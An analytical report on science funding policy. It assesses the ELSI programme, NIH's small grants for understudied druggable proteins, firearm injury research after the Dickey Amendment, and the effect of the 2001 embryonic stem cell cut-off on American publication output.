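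Working to the genome project's timetable gave ethicists influence. Because the HapMap researchers worked with ethicists from the start, they consulted the communities they took samples from and agreed on careful names for each population. Ethicists who had chosen their questions independently might have asked harder ones but had less influence on how they were answered. The law gave American bioethicists a steady reason to study genetics and no comparable reason to study, say, drug pricing, though the work this left undone is difficult to measure.

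### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

The programme was meant to influence policy as well as study it. *We have never been ELSI researchers* quotes its original goals, which included developing "policy options". But the working group sat inside the agencies' advisory structure and had little influence outside it, and a peer-reviewed grants programme is too slow to write policy. In 2003 the programme's own advisers concluded that NHGRI had no mandate to oversee policymaking. The clearest failure was on gene patents. The 1993 law named them as a subject, yet Boyer and McEwen admit that the programme had no major influence on patent policy until a centre at Duke University began working on gene patents more than ten years later.

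The ELSI programme's supporters make their biggest claim about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how US health insurers and employers may use genetic information. Boyer and McEwen write that early ELSI work on discrimination provided a foundation for the Act. A 1991 workshop funded by the programme did name discrimination by employers and insurers as one of its four policy priorities. But Congress took another 17 years to act, and Boyer and McEwen do not trace any part of the law to a particular study. Legislators may have taken definitions and arguments from the research but voted for the Act for other reasons. Some outside specialists are also unconvinced by the programme's wider record, and *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) says that its policy impact "remains controversial" after 35 years. The case for the programme's influence is stronger for clinical guidelines,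 where the path from the cystic fibrosis studies to the recommendations is short and well documented.

### Maturity

| Sign | Sequencing technology | ELSI research |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funders | Companies, DARPA and NHGRI | Programmes in several countries, but NHGRI dominates in the US |
| Training and jobs | Career awards for physical scientists in the 1990s; posts at companies and sequencing centres | Training at NHGRI-funded centres since 2004 |
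| Shared venues and standards | Grantee meetings and common cost measures, but no single measure of accuracy for newer machines | A congress every two years and shared guidance on consent |
| Use by outsiders | Medicine, farming, ancestry tests and police work | Clinical guidelines and consent rules; disputed influence on laws |
| Survival without the first funder | Very likely | Untested in the US |

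Sequencing technology passes almost every test. NHGRI cut the budget of its sequencing centres from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, but sequencing kept getting cheaper. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that there are now so many companies and customers that a single cost curve can no longer describe the field. Cheap sequencing did not lead biologists to study every gene it revealed, but the calls for proposals never included that goal.

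The state of ELSI research is more precarious. Its 2024 congress drew more than 300 people from 19 countries, and in spring 2025 its resource centre was still running monthly forums, according to ELSIhub. NHGRI money supports both. Dolan, Cho and Lee (2025) disclose in their editorial, *ELSIcon2024*, that NHGRI also paid for the journal issue that followed the congress and supported all three of their salaries. One contributor to that issue warns that recent changes to federal research funding may push academics further towards partnerships with industry, which would replace dependence on federal money with dependence on companies.

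Two funding changes have partly tested whether the field can survive without dedicated support. The Department of Energy closed its ethics programme after scientists finished the first genome sequence, but NIH continued its own, so American researchers still had a funder. The European Commission moved its support from ethical, legal and social "aspects" to a broader theme, "responsible research and innovation", so researchers had to adapt or relabel their work to fit the new theme, or look for funding elsewhere.

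The 1993 law gives American ELSI researchers some protection that most small fields lack. NIH could stop issuing most of its RFAs without asking Congress, but the 5% minimum stays in force unless Congress repeals it or the director certifies a shortage of good proposals. Because the minimum is a percentage of one institute's budget, the guaranteed amount will fall if that budget shrinks.

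## Understudied genes: a call limited to neglected proteins

The Human Genome Project gave biologists a nearly complete list of human genes, including roughly 20,000 that carry instructions for making proteins. Most later research was on genes they were already studying. In 2014 NIH began funding a programme on neglected proteins, and from 2018 it offered small grants restricted to proteins on a published list. It awarded 98 of these grants. Nobody appears to have checked whether the listed proteins then gained more attention than similar unlisted ones.

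### The same genes before and after

Aled Edwards of the University of Toronto and five colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2011 with a commentary in *Nature*, "Too many roads not taken". According to BioWorld, they found that more than 75% of research on human proteins still focused on 10% of them, all known before the genome was fully mapped. They presented the detailed data in a companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011).

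The companion paper counts publications on each of the 518 human kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. Researchers published the full list of the family in 2002. The 50 kinases with the most papers by then had 84% of all kinase papers up to that year, and the same 50 had 77% of the papers from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009. The 300 least popular kinases of 2002 got only 5% of the papers in 2009. Three kinases did become popular, after geneticists linked one of them to cancer and the other two to Parkinson's disease.

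Among the 48 nuclear receptors, proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules, the share of papers on the six most popular barely changed, from 71% in 1999 to 72% in 2009.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to all protein-coding genes. Genes first reported by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Another 27% had never received the equivalent of one full paper. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that, at the current rate, researchers would need at least five decades to study every gene adequately.

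Popular genes do matter more, to some extent. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in genome-wide studies, but they received 13 times as much attention. This comparison is a little unfair, because sorting genes by attention guarantees a wide gap in attention.

A second test by Stoeger and colleagues is more convincing. They tried to predict how much NIH money went to work on each gene. Their predictions used features such as the gene's length and how much of its protein cells make, along with the dates when researchers first described the equivalent genes in other organisms, including animals. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding 3,176 facts about links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73, and the disease facts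 alone gave 0.43. NIH's spending on a gene was therefore more closely related to how easy the gene had been to find and study than to its known role in disease.

Some neglected genes are still hard to study. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that they tend to be evolutionarily younger and active at lower levels in fewer tissues. But Stoeger and colleagues found data that could help plan experiments on 83% of the genes that had never had a full paper, so technical difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why they are neglected.

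### Why researchers return to familiar genes

Isserlin and colleagues argue that research tools matter most in determining which proteins get studied, and nuclear receptors were an unusually good test case. Biologists discovered about 30 of these receptors in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Drug companies then tried to make a chemical probe, a small molecule that switches a single protein on or off, for each one, but succeeded with only some. By 2009, eight receptors had become major new topics, and anyone could buy a good probe for each of them. All of the 19 most studied receptors had such a probe, compared with 2 of the other 29.

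The companies tried to make probes for the whole family, so their choice of targets doesn't easily explain the pattern. The timing also fits, because interest in a receptor usually rose after its probe came out. But companies may have tried harder with receptors that looked promising, and suppliers prefer to stock what customers already want. Isserlin and colleagues accept that they cannot separate cause from correlation. Selective probes were scarce across the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of cells, and attention there mostly followed genetic links to disease.

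Grant reviewers are another proposed cause. Applicants usually have to show preliminary data and explain how their project builds on existing knowledge, which is difficult if there is almost none. Reviewers often dismiss proposals on unstudied proteins as "fishing expeditions". NIH already had grants for exploratory research that didn't require preliminary data, but Stoeger and colleagues found that researchers with these grants still mostly studied familiar genes, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. NIH's schemes for innovative research and for training reproduced the usual imbalance too.

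Researchers may have had good reasons to be cautious. Getting a paper into a leading journal takes more work when the protein is new, which is a problem for doctoral students and untenured scientists, who have deadlines. Stoeger and colleagues also report that work on little-studied genes can harm the careers of junior researchers.

The fear that work on understudied genes will be ignored seems less justified. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that since 2001, papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. That doesn't remove the career risk, because citation counts leave out projects that never led to a paper, such as a student's three years of work on an obscure protein that produced nothing to publish.

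### Genes that disappear before publication

Many modern experiments test thousands of genes at once, so they should identify neglected ones. Richardson and colleagues looked for the point at which researchers drop those genes. They took the genes with statistically significant results ("hits") in published experiments and checked which ones appeared in the titles and abstracts of the papers reporting the experiments, and of later papers citing them. The table gives their figures for two of the four kinds of experiment they examined: transcriptomics, which measures the activity of each gene, and CRISPR screens, which disable genes one by one.

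| | Transcriptomics | CRISPR screens |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 148 | 15 |
| Genes that were hits | 18,295 | 9,268 |
| Hits named in original titles and abstracts | 161 | 18 |
| Later papers citing the originals | 1,678 | 18 |
| Hits named in later titles and abstracts | 692 | 19 |

No abstract has room for thousands of genes, so researchers have to choose which ones to name. The hits as a whole were about as well studied as human genes in general, but those named in titles and abstracts were much better studied. Later papers mostly showed the same preference or a slightly weaker one. Richardson and colleagues conclude that neglected genes drop out between the end of the experiment and the report of its results.

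A mention in an abstract is only a rough sign that researchers looked at a gene more closely, since some teams may have followed up an obscure hit without success. Still, a funder that wants work on neglected genes will probably gain little by paying for more experiments of this kind, because they already find many such genes.

Edwards had made a similar argument in a 2011 interview with The Scientist. He said that tools for unstudied proteins had no commercial value and were hard to justify in an ordinary proposal, so somebody would have to set money aside for them. He expected resistance from scientists who saw excellent projects going unfunded and did not think work on unstudied proteins was worth doing.

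### A published list of eligible proteins

NIH called its programme Illuminating the Druggable Genome. A protein is "druggable" if a drug-like molecule could probably bind to it. NIH has estimated that there are 3,000 to 4,000 of them, while existing drugs act on only a few hundred.

NIH launched the Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG) programme in 2013 and made the first awards in 2014, according to the IDG page of NCATS, the NIH centre that helped to run it. The three-year pilot covered four protein families and began with $5.8 million for eight institutions and NIH's own laboratories, CenterWatch (2014) reported. The main phase started in 2017 and dropped the nuclear receptors. It kept kinases, ion channels and G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), which pass signals into cells, but excluded the GPCRs used for smell. NIH chose these families because each had enough neglected members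 and already included the targets of many successful drugs. Budget tables from the NIH Common Fund, which paid for the programme, show about $13 million a year for three successive years.

Most of the money seems to have gone to centres that built databases and tools. The small grants were a sideline, but they are the clearest example in this history of an eligibility rule designed to fill a gap. The terms of the last call, NIH's *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied G Protein-Coupled Receptors, Ion Channels, and Protein Kinases* (2022), were as follows:

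- Each grant paid up to $100,000 in direct costs for one year and was not renewable.
- Most of the work had to be on proteins named in the call, which listed just over 300.
- A protein could be on the list if it met two of three conditions: a score below 50 on a measure of how much scientists had written about it, little or no NIH funding, and research materials available from the programme.
- NIH would not accept clinical trials, clinical drug development or work identical to that of its own centres.

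In its first call, in 2018, NIH allowed well-studied proteins only as controls and told reviewers that applicants did not need preliminary data. By 2022, NIH had removed about 40 of the roughly 100 ion channels on the 2018 list and added more than 20 bitter taste receptors.

Reviewers can check a protein's name against the list, so an applicant cannot relabel a project on a famous kinase as one on an obscure kinase. But a laboratory that works on a famous kinase can propose a project on a neglected relative and keep most of its methods. Getting anyone to make a larger change would probably take more than $100,000, given how much extra money scientists want before they will change topic.

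Illuminating the Druggable Genome's *IDG associated R03 grants* lists five rounds, with 16, 17, 24, 20 and 21 awards. NIH had planned for up to seven grants in the first round and 10 to 12 in the last, so it evidently found more applications worth funding than it had expected. The award counts don't show whether the applicants were new to neglected proteins.

### Whether small grants were enough

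The programme's scientists and its critics argued about this soon after the first call. Stoeger and colleagues had urged funders to issue calls for unpredictable research and to give innovators stable, long-term support. In *Far away from the lamppost*, Oprea, Jan and colleagues (2018) replied that such efforts already existed. They cited their own programme and an international project to breed mice that each lack one gene. That project had already investigated 47% of the 500 neglected genes that Stoeger and colleagues had identified as especially promising.

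Oprea and colleagues also admitted that some programmes were producing data and materials faster than researchers could keep track of them. This rather weakens their case, because a gene can have a mouse model and a database entry but hardly any papers.

Stoeger and colleagues welcomed the programme in *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"* (2018), but doubted that a year and $100,000 would be enough to make tools from scratch and overcome the pressure to conform. They also calculated that the programme's list and their own 500 genes together left out about 18,000 others.

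The doubt about money is strongest for proteins without any tools. *The Kinase Chemogenomic Set (KCGS)* reports that a shared collection of kinase inhibitors from 2021 covered 37 of the 162 neglected kinases that the programme had nominated. For the others, a grant holder might have had to spend much of the year making or finding a usable molecule. NIH intended the grants to produce preliminary data for a full-sized grant application, so their success depends largely on how many holders later won a full-sized grant.

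### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to compare attention to the listed proteins with attention to similar unlisted ones. *Moving targets in drug discovery* tracks research by protein family, but its data cover 1998 to 2017, before the first small grant. Later evidence that research remains concentrated on familiar genes is of little use for judging the programme, because its 300 proteins are less than 2% of the total.

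A rise in papers on the listed proteins after 2018 would prove little by itself. A single discovery about a disease can multiply the number of papers on a little-studied protein, as happened with the three kinases that gained attention in the 2000s.

A sound study would match each listed protein with an unlisted one that had a similar number of papers in 2017, a similar rate of publication growth, and similar research tools and links to disease. Neglected nuclear receptors are possible matches, since NIH dropped that family after the pilot, but there are few of them. Other druggable families would supply more, although some families are easier to study than others.

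The 2022 call's cut-off score of 50 allows a second comparison, within the chosen families. A protein that scored 49 had received almost the same attention as one that scored 51, but was more likely to be eligible. If the number of papers later grew faster for proteins just below the cut-off than for those just above it, eligibility would be the likely reason. The result might be imprecise, because a protein could also qualify through the other two conditions and few proteins may have scored close to 50.

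Either study should leave out papers by the programme's own grant holders, whose output on the listed proteins would rise almost by definition. It would be better to measure how many other laboratories began studying a protein and whether they won money from other sources. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the grants from that of the tools, perhaps by comparing listed proteins that got a new probe but no grant with those that got a grant but no probe. The last grants ran until July 2024, so papers that build on them may not appear until the late 2020s.

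### After the programme

NIH has no open calls under the programme. The programme's most widely usable product is probably Pharos, a website where anyone can look up what is known about any human protein. According to the NIH Common Fund's *Illuminating the Druggable Genome program developed resources to discover new drug targets*, the underlying database draws on more than 80 sources. It sorts proteins into four levels: targets of existing drugs, proteins known to bind small molecules, proteins with a well-understood biological role, and the rest, which are largely unexplored. The NIH Common Fund reports that the programme also produced chemical probes, cell lines, mice and other materials for more than 100 neglected proteins.

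Databases need money after a programme ends. The NIH RePORTER grant record *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Data Coordinating Center* describes a $300,000 award in 2024 to keep the programme's data available, and refers to material "at risk of becoming lost".

Six NIH institutes and centres also used an eligibility list in a later call, *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied Proteins Associated with Rare Diseases*. It offers the same type of small grant for listed proteins from druggable families, but each protein must already have a known link to a rare disease, according to the rare-disease research consortium IRDiRC. This excludes the most obscure proteins, whose links to disease nobody has looked for. NIH first issued the call as an RFA and later reissued it as a programme announcement, which usually has no money set aside.

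## Firearm injury research after the Dickey Amendment

In 1996 the US Congress attached a rule to the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that forbade the agency to use its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The rule was much vaguer than NIH's list, which named the eligible proteins. It did not mention research, yet CDC largely stopped paying for studies of firearm injuries for more than twenty years. Congress restored the money from 2020 and the field grew, but by mid-2026 the government had again stopped funding new studies.

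### How a rule about advocacy stopped research

The rule is named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, who introduced it with the support of the National Rifle Association (NRA). *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) notes that Congress also cut CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency spent on firearm injury research. According to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, Congress in effect moved that $2.6 million to research on brain injuries.

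The CDC was already forbidden to lobby for legislation, so its officials had to work out what the Dickey Amendment added. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre, took it as a threat. He explains in The Politic's *The Right to Research* that members of Congress could now write to a research centre and accuse it of breaking the rule, and that replying might take months of work.

It was also unclear what counted as promotion. The rule was a reaction to studies that linked gun ownership to harm. The NRA's chief lobbyist later said his group did not object to "legitimate medical science", only to the promotion of the idea that owning a gun was a disease, according to Physics Today's *Evaluating the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on science*. On that view, a study might break the rule by finding that guns in the home are dangerous, and officials could not know a study's result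 before funding it.

Officials risked very little by turning down a study, but funding the wrong one could put the injury centre's budget at risk. This created a chilling effect, in which people avoid what a rule allows because they cannot tell where the limit is or fear punishment for going near it. The effect reached well beyond CDC. Charles Branas, a researcher at Columbia University, told The Trace that when he was a graduate student, senior colleagues asked students to take the "f-word", firearms, out of their proposals and manuscripts. The relabelling was meant to hide the topic from funders, rather than to match a call for proposals, because the colleagues feared that one project could cost a whole university unit its funding.

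Republicans in Congress maintain that the rule prohibited only advocacy, according to Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA*. The rule's wording supports this, but Dickey came to regret its effect, and in December 2015 he urged Congress to fund firearm injury research.

### Two clarifications and an appropriation

In 2011 Congress extended the Dickey Amendment's restriction to NIH. In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama issued a memorandum that told CDC, NIH and other health agencies to study the causes of gun violence. NIH used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time that year, but three years later Betz and colleagues could find only three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury. Congress gave CDC no new money for the subject. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress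 clarified that the restriction did not prohibit research. Critics said the clarification was inconsequential without funding.

In December 2019 Congress appropriated $25 million a year, split equally between CDC and NIH, and the agencies awarded the first grants in 2020. The Dickey Amendment remained in force, so its wording cannot fully explain why CDC stopped funding research in 1996 or why it started again. Money set aside for the research seems to have mattered more, perhaps because officials took it as a sign that Congress wanted the work done.

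The 2013 memorandum may still have helped at NIH, which had a large general budget. Two analyses found that federal funding for firearm research rose before Congress reserved any money for it. John Lott, an opponent of gun control, used a federal grants database to show that annual funding rose from $1.9 million in 2011–14 to $10.8 million in 2015–18. He presented the figures to a House subcommittee as *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019). An analysis by The Trace, republished by the Texas television station KVIA, found smaller amounts, with nearly $25 million in the five years before 2020 and about $500,000 a year in the decade before that.

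### Did the number of papers fall?

Ted Alcorn said in an interview, *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period*, that his study found a 64% fall in the share of scientific research devoted to gun violence between 1998 and 2012. The number of articles in his data stayed level. Alcorn worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that supported the study. Its press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), wrongly described a 64% fall in articles, and The Huffington Post made the same mistake that year.

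Firearm research can shrink as a share of medical research even when the number of firearm papers holds steady. Lott found that the number of medical journal articles on firearms was roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, while the number on all subjects grew by 133%. If the total rises from 100 to 233 and the number of firearm papers stays the same, their share falls to 100/233, or 43%, of its earlier level, a drop of 57%.

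Two other studies used different measures. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) calculated papers about gun violence in the United States as a share of all papers in clinical, life and social science journals. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) covered only research on children and adolescents, and compared firearms with other leading causes of death.

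| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alcorn | Number of articles | Level from 1999 to 2012 |
| Alcorn | Share of all scientific research | Down 64% from 1998 to 2012 |
| Lott | Number of medical journal articles | Roughly level from 1996 to 2012 |
| Chien and colleagues | Share of papers in selected fields | Level from 1996 to 2002, then down 8.4% a year to 2011 |
| Ladapo and colleagues | Youth studies, against other causes of death | Smaller rise than expected from 1991 to 2010 |

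So research on gun violence stopped growing while the rest of science expanded. The number of papers on gun violence may also have fallen in the 2000s. Their share of all papers in those fields declined by 8.4% a year for nine years, which cut it by more than half. Their number could have held steady only if the total in those fields had more than doubled in that time, and in Chien's data the total less than tripled over the whole 38 years.

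It is harder to say how much of this the Dickey Amendment caused. The share did not start to fall until six years after the rule, a long delay even allowing for the time it takes to finish and publish a study. The clearest fall was in the social and behavioural sciences, at 9.8% a year from 2001 to 2011. The clinical sciences had a steeper dip from 2004 to 2008, but it was not statistically significant. Gun homicides had also dropped steeply in the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. Ladapo's comparison with other causes of death deals with some of these problems, but the number of papers on a disease can grow for reasons unrelated to guns. If researchers were taking the word "firearms" out of their manuscripts, searches for that word would also exaggerate the decline.

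Lott argues that federal money hardly mattered, because only 3.2% of the medical papers on firearms from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged any. This is a fair objection to the claim that Congress shut the field down, but a count of papers gives a quick analysis of existing police data the same weight as a five-year trial. Researchers without federal grants relied on foundation money, state funding and their own salaries, which could not pay for trials or large-scale data collection. Federal statistics on gun ownership and defensive gun use remain sparse, and researchers with new grants cannot recover data that nobody collected at the time.

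### Guns compared with other causes of death

In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, Stark and Shah (2017) estimated how federal research funding and the number of publications generally rise with the death rate across the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. They used that relationship to predict how much funding and how many publications gun violence would have had between 2004 and 2015, based on its death rate.

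| | Predicted | Actual | Actual as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Gun violence was the least researched of 30 leading causes of death relative to its death rate, and the second least funded. It killed about as many people as sepsis but received 0.7% as much funding. That comparison angered critics, according to The Trace's *Young Scientist Compared Gun Deaths to Other Leading Causes* (2017).

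Lott objects that laboratory research on disease costs more than research on guns, and that a search of medical publications misses work by economists and criminologists. Both points are reasonable, and they make the 1.6% figure a poor guide to how much the government should spend. But they don't explain why guns also received less money and attention than car crashes and poisonings, which are closer comparisons.

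The study is weaker evidence about the effect of the Dickey Amendment. It has no figures from before 1996, and the only cause of death with less funding relative to its death rate was falls, a subject no member of Congress had tried to keep researchers from studying. Stark and Shah accept that injury research generally lacks support. They cite an article on firearm deaths whose title ends "who cares?" and which was published in 1986, ten years before the amendment.

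### Crime rather than injury

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Department of Justice, continued to fund gun research after 1996, with a focus on crime. In *Knowing Through Crime*, Carlson and James (2022) read the abstracts of gun violence projects that NIJ, NIH and the National Science Foundation supported between 1996 and 2016. Most treated gun violence as the result of deliberate criminal acts and looked to policing or prison for solutions. Even the public health projects often included criminal behaviour or criminal justice policy, which Carlson and James suggest may have made them easier to fund. They had no abstracts from before the amendment, so they cannot show that the emphasis on crime was new.

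In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted federally funded papers by funding agency and type of injury. A paper could cover more than one type.

| Subject | Health agencies | NIJ |
|---|---|---|
| Community violence | 61% | 65% |
| Suicide | 57% | 7% |
| Accidental injury | 23% | 5% |
| Mass shootings | 1% | 7% |

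About 60% of American gun deaths are suicides. The justice department has little reason to study them, so when the health agencies withdrew, research on gun suicide lost its most likely source of funding. None of the 60 NIJ papers reported an experiment, compared with 27 of the 526 from health agencies. Experiments are expensive, and NIJ had much less to spend. Even in 2020–22, its firearm grants came to about $2 million a year, while NIH's came to $33.5 million and CDC's to $16.3 million by the same broad count.

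### A shortage of mentors

Alcorn counted only about a dozen researchers actively publishing on gun violence in any given year, and that count had barely changed when the number of papers began to recover in 2013. Betz and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the lack of funding had "dried up the pipeline" of new scientists.

Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, tried to trace that pipeline by drawing a family tree of firearm researchers in public health, based on the order of names on their papers. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior scientist who supervised it. Wiebe counted someone as a founder if they led a firearm paper without a senior author who had previously led one. When a founder later appeared as senior author on a newcomer's first firearm paper, the newcomer joined the second generation. Later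 generations were defined the same way.

He found 91 founders by late 2023, but only 24 researchers in the third generation. Of the second generation, 35% had brought in anyone from the third, and only five lines reached a fourth. The founder of the whole field, who published in 1974, has one successor and no further descendants.

These losses compound. Suppose a mentor would have trained three researchers, one of whom would have trained three more. If the mentor leaves before training anyone, the field eventually loses seven researchers, including the mentor. Replacing them also takes time. The most productive founder on Wiebe's tree, who had 20 direct successors, waited ten years for the first.

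The tree does not show that the Dickey Amendment broke these lines. Wiebe had no other field to compare with, and many of the second generation are probably too new to have trained anyone. He started from prominent authors he knew and worked outwards through their collaborators, and a senior author is not always a mentor. His dates also complicate the story of an exodus, because 17 founders appeared in each of the 1990s and 2000s, and 31 in the 2010s. People kept entering the field during the freeze, but few established a line of successors.

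### After the money returned

Lin and several of the same colleagues reported in *JAMA Surgery* in 2024 that clinical trials rose by 90% and publications by 86% after federal funding returned. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* cites their paper as evidence that research grew "correspondingly" with about $150 million of federal money between 2019 and 2024.

A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of the grants from growth that was already under way. According to Chien and colleagues, gun violence papers' share of the literature had been growing by 20% a year since 2011. Private foundations and some states had also begun to pay for research, and shootings were rising. The *JAMA Surgery* study ends in 2022, when The Trace reported that projects from the first grants were only just beginning to produce results, so many of the extra papers must have come from work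 that started earlier. The rise in trials is better evidence that the grants had an effect, because trials need money before they can begin. Economists who studied the 2001 limits on stem cell research had a better comparison group.

There were other signs of recovery. NIH, CDC and NIJ funded training as well as research, and the field's first national conference was planned for November 2022. Researchers told The Trace that they no longer had to disguise their topic.

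The recovery depended heavily on the federal government. In spring 2025 the Trump administration laid off more than 2,400 CDC employees, and the agency's Division of Violence Prevention lost about three-quarters of its staff, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention's *CDC Data Is Helping Combat Gun Violence*. That September a House spending bill proposed ending the research funding, a move the gun-control group GIFFORDS criticized in *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025). Congress kept the funding, and COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) lists the usual $12.5 million each for CDC and NIH.

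Although the appropriation reserved money for this research, it did not lead to new studies. In a July *New York Times* investigation, *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports*, Stolberg (2026) found that the Trump administration had funded no new research beyond its obligations on existing grants. It had never awarded $12.9 million in grants that the Biden administration announced in 2024. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House hearing in April that he considered gun violence a matter for law enforcement, not public health. Officials' decisions had also limited the research after 1996, when they read the Dickey Amendment as a ban, although it did not contain one.

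Private funders are not filling the gap. RAND has closed its National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which had put more than $33 million into 74 projects, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *RAND ends 2 gun violence research initiatives* (2026). The state-funded New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center raised its grants from about $700,000 a year to $1.1 million and received far more applications than usual, its director said in the centre's *Jan 2026. Trace Article* (2026).

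The day after *The New York Times* asked it for comment, the administration posted two notices of violence prevention studies that CDC planned to fund, neither of which mentioned firearms.

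## Human embryonic stem cells and the 2001 cut-off date

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a second budget rule from 1996 named after Jay Dickey, forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has renewed it every year since. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that under this rule researchers could use federal money to study stem cells that scientists had already taken from embryos by the day of his announcement, but not any taken later. American work in the field fell behind for about three years and then largely recovered, mainly at universities that could find other money.

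### What the rule opened and closed

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Biologists usually take them from five-day-old embryos made by in vitro fertilisation, and removing the cells destroys the embryo. The cells can keep dividing in the laboratory, and biologists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a line. In 1998, James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin reported the first human lines, which it had made with money from the biotechnology company Geron.

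In 1999 a government lawyer concluded that the Dickey-Wicker Amendment did not cover research on cells that someone else had extracted with private money, because the cells were not embryos. NIH invited proposals in August 2000 and planned to review them the following March, but the new Bush administration put the proposals on hold.

The August 2001 decision opened federal funding to human embryonic stem cell research, for which NIH had never made a grant. But it excluded all future lines, which scientists had expected a year earlier to be eligible. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013) puts the number of eligible lines at 21. Most of the older lines had grown on a layer of mouse cells and were contaminated, so they were poorly suited to treating patients. In 2005 the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells, out of roughly $550 million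 for stem cells of all kinds.

The rule excluded cell lines created after the announcement from federal funding. Researchers could not avoid it by relabelling their work, and nobody had to guess what it covered, as CDC officials had to with firearms. The rule did not restrict private or state money, but a scientist who used such money for newer lines and also held a federal grant had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, this often meant building a duplicate laboratory with money that could have gone to research.

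### Estimating the missing research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much American scientists would have published on embryonic stem cells without the 2001 cut-off. A rise in American papers would not show that the cut-off was harmless, because papers on the subject were increasing almost everywhere after 1998.

They began with a set of core papers from a review of stem cell science that NIH published in June 2001. The review identified 110 important articles. Seventeen concerned human embryonic stem cells, and 16 of those were in the citation database. The review came out before the rule, so the rule could not have influenced the choice of articles.

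Next they counted the papers that cited each core paper, year by year up to 2007, and treated these as research that built on it. They reasoned that almost anyone who worked on these cells would have to cite at least one of the 16 core papers. They classed each citing paper as American or foreign by its corresponding author's address.

The comparison group came from RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes. Ambion, a company that sold products for the technique, had published a list of the field's founding papers, and Furman and colleagues used 51 of them. American researchers had pioneered both RNA interference and human embryonic stem cell research in 1998, and both excited biologists. Few laboratories could easily switch from one to the other, and no politician had tried to limit RNA interference.

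In the last step, Furman and colleagues made a difference-in-differences comparison, adjusting for each core paper's age and general popularity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that American scientists published 100 papers citing the stem cell core for every 100 published abroad before 2001, and only 54 afterwards. In RNA interference, the American figure falls from 140 to 126 for every 100 abroad. The stem cell ratio is now 54% of its old level and the RNA interference ratio 90%. Dividing 54 by 90 gives 60%, so American stem cell output is 40% lower than it would have been if its ratio had changed as it did in RNA interference.

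They concluded that American output lagged 35% to 40% behind the expected level after the rule, with most of the shortfall in 2001 to 2003. Their yearly estimates are as follows:

| Year | US output relative to expectation | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −36% | No |
| 2000 | −11% | No |
| 2001 | −51% | Yes |
| 2002 | −58% | Yes |
| 2003 | −60% | Yes |
| 2004 | −33% | Yes |
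| 2005 | −26% | Yes |
| 2006 | −34% | Yes |
| 2007 | −21% | No |

The 2001 figure is hard to attribute to the rule, because Bush announced it in August and Furman and colleagues themselves assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the fall in 2001 to uncertainty after the presidential election, and concede that uncertainty rather than the rule may have discouraged research. Even the election seems rather late to have halved the year's papers. The 1999 estimate is also low, although it is imprecise. Some of the gap may therefore have had nothing to do with Bush, perhaps because laboratories abroad were already catching up. The low point in 2002 and 2003 fits the timing of the rule much better.

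### Whether RNA interference is a fair comparison

RNA interference grew much faster than human embryonic stem cell research, with citations to its core papers rising from under 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004. Of its 51 founding papers, 34 had a corresponding author in the United States, compared with 5 of the 16 for stem cells. Thomson's discovery was also patented in the United States but not elsewhere. Furman and colleagues argue in reply that the patents did not change in 2001 and that the American share of citations was similar in the two fields before then.

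They also compared the human embryonic stem cell papers with two other groups: papers on any subject printed next to them in the same journals, and research on adult and animal stem cells.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
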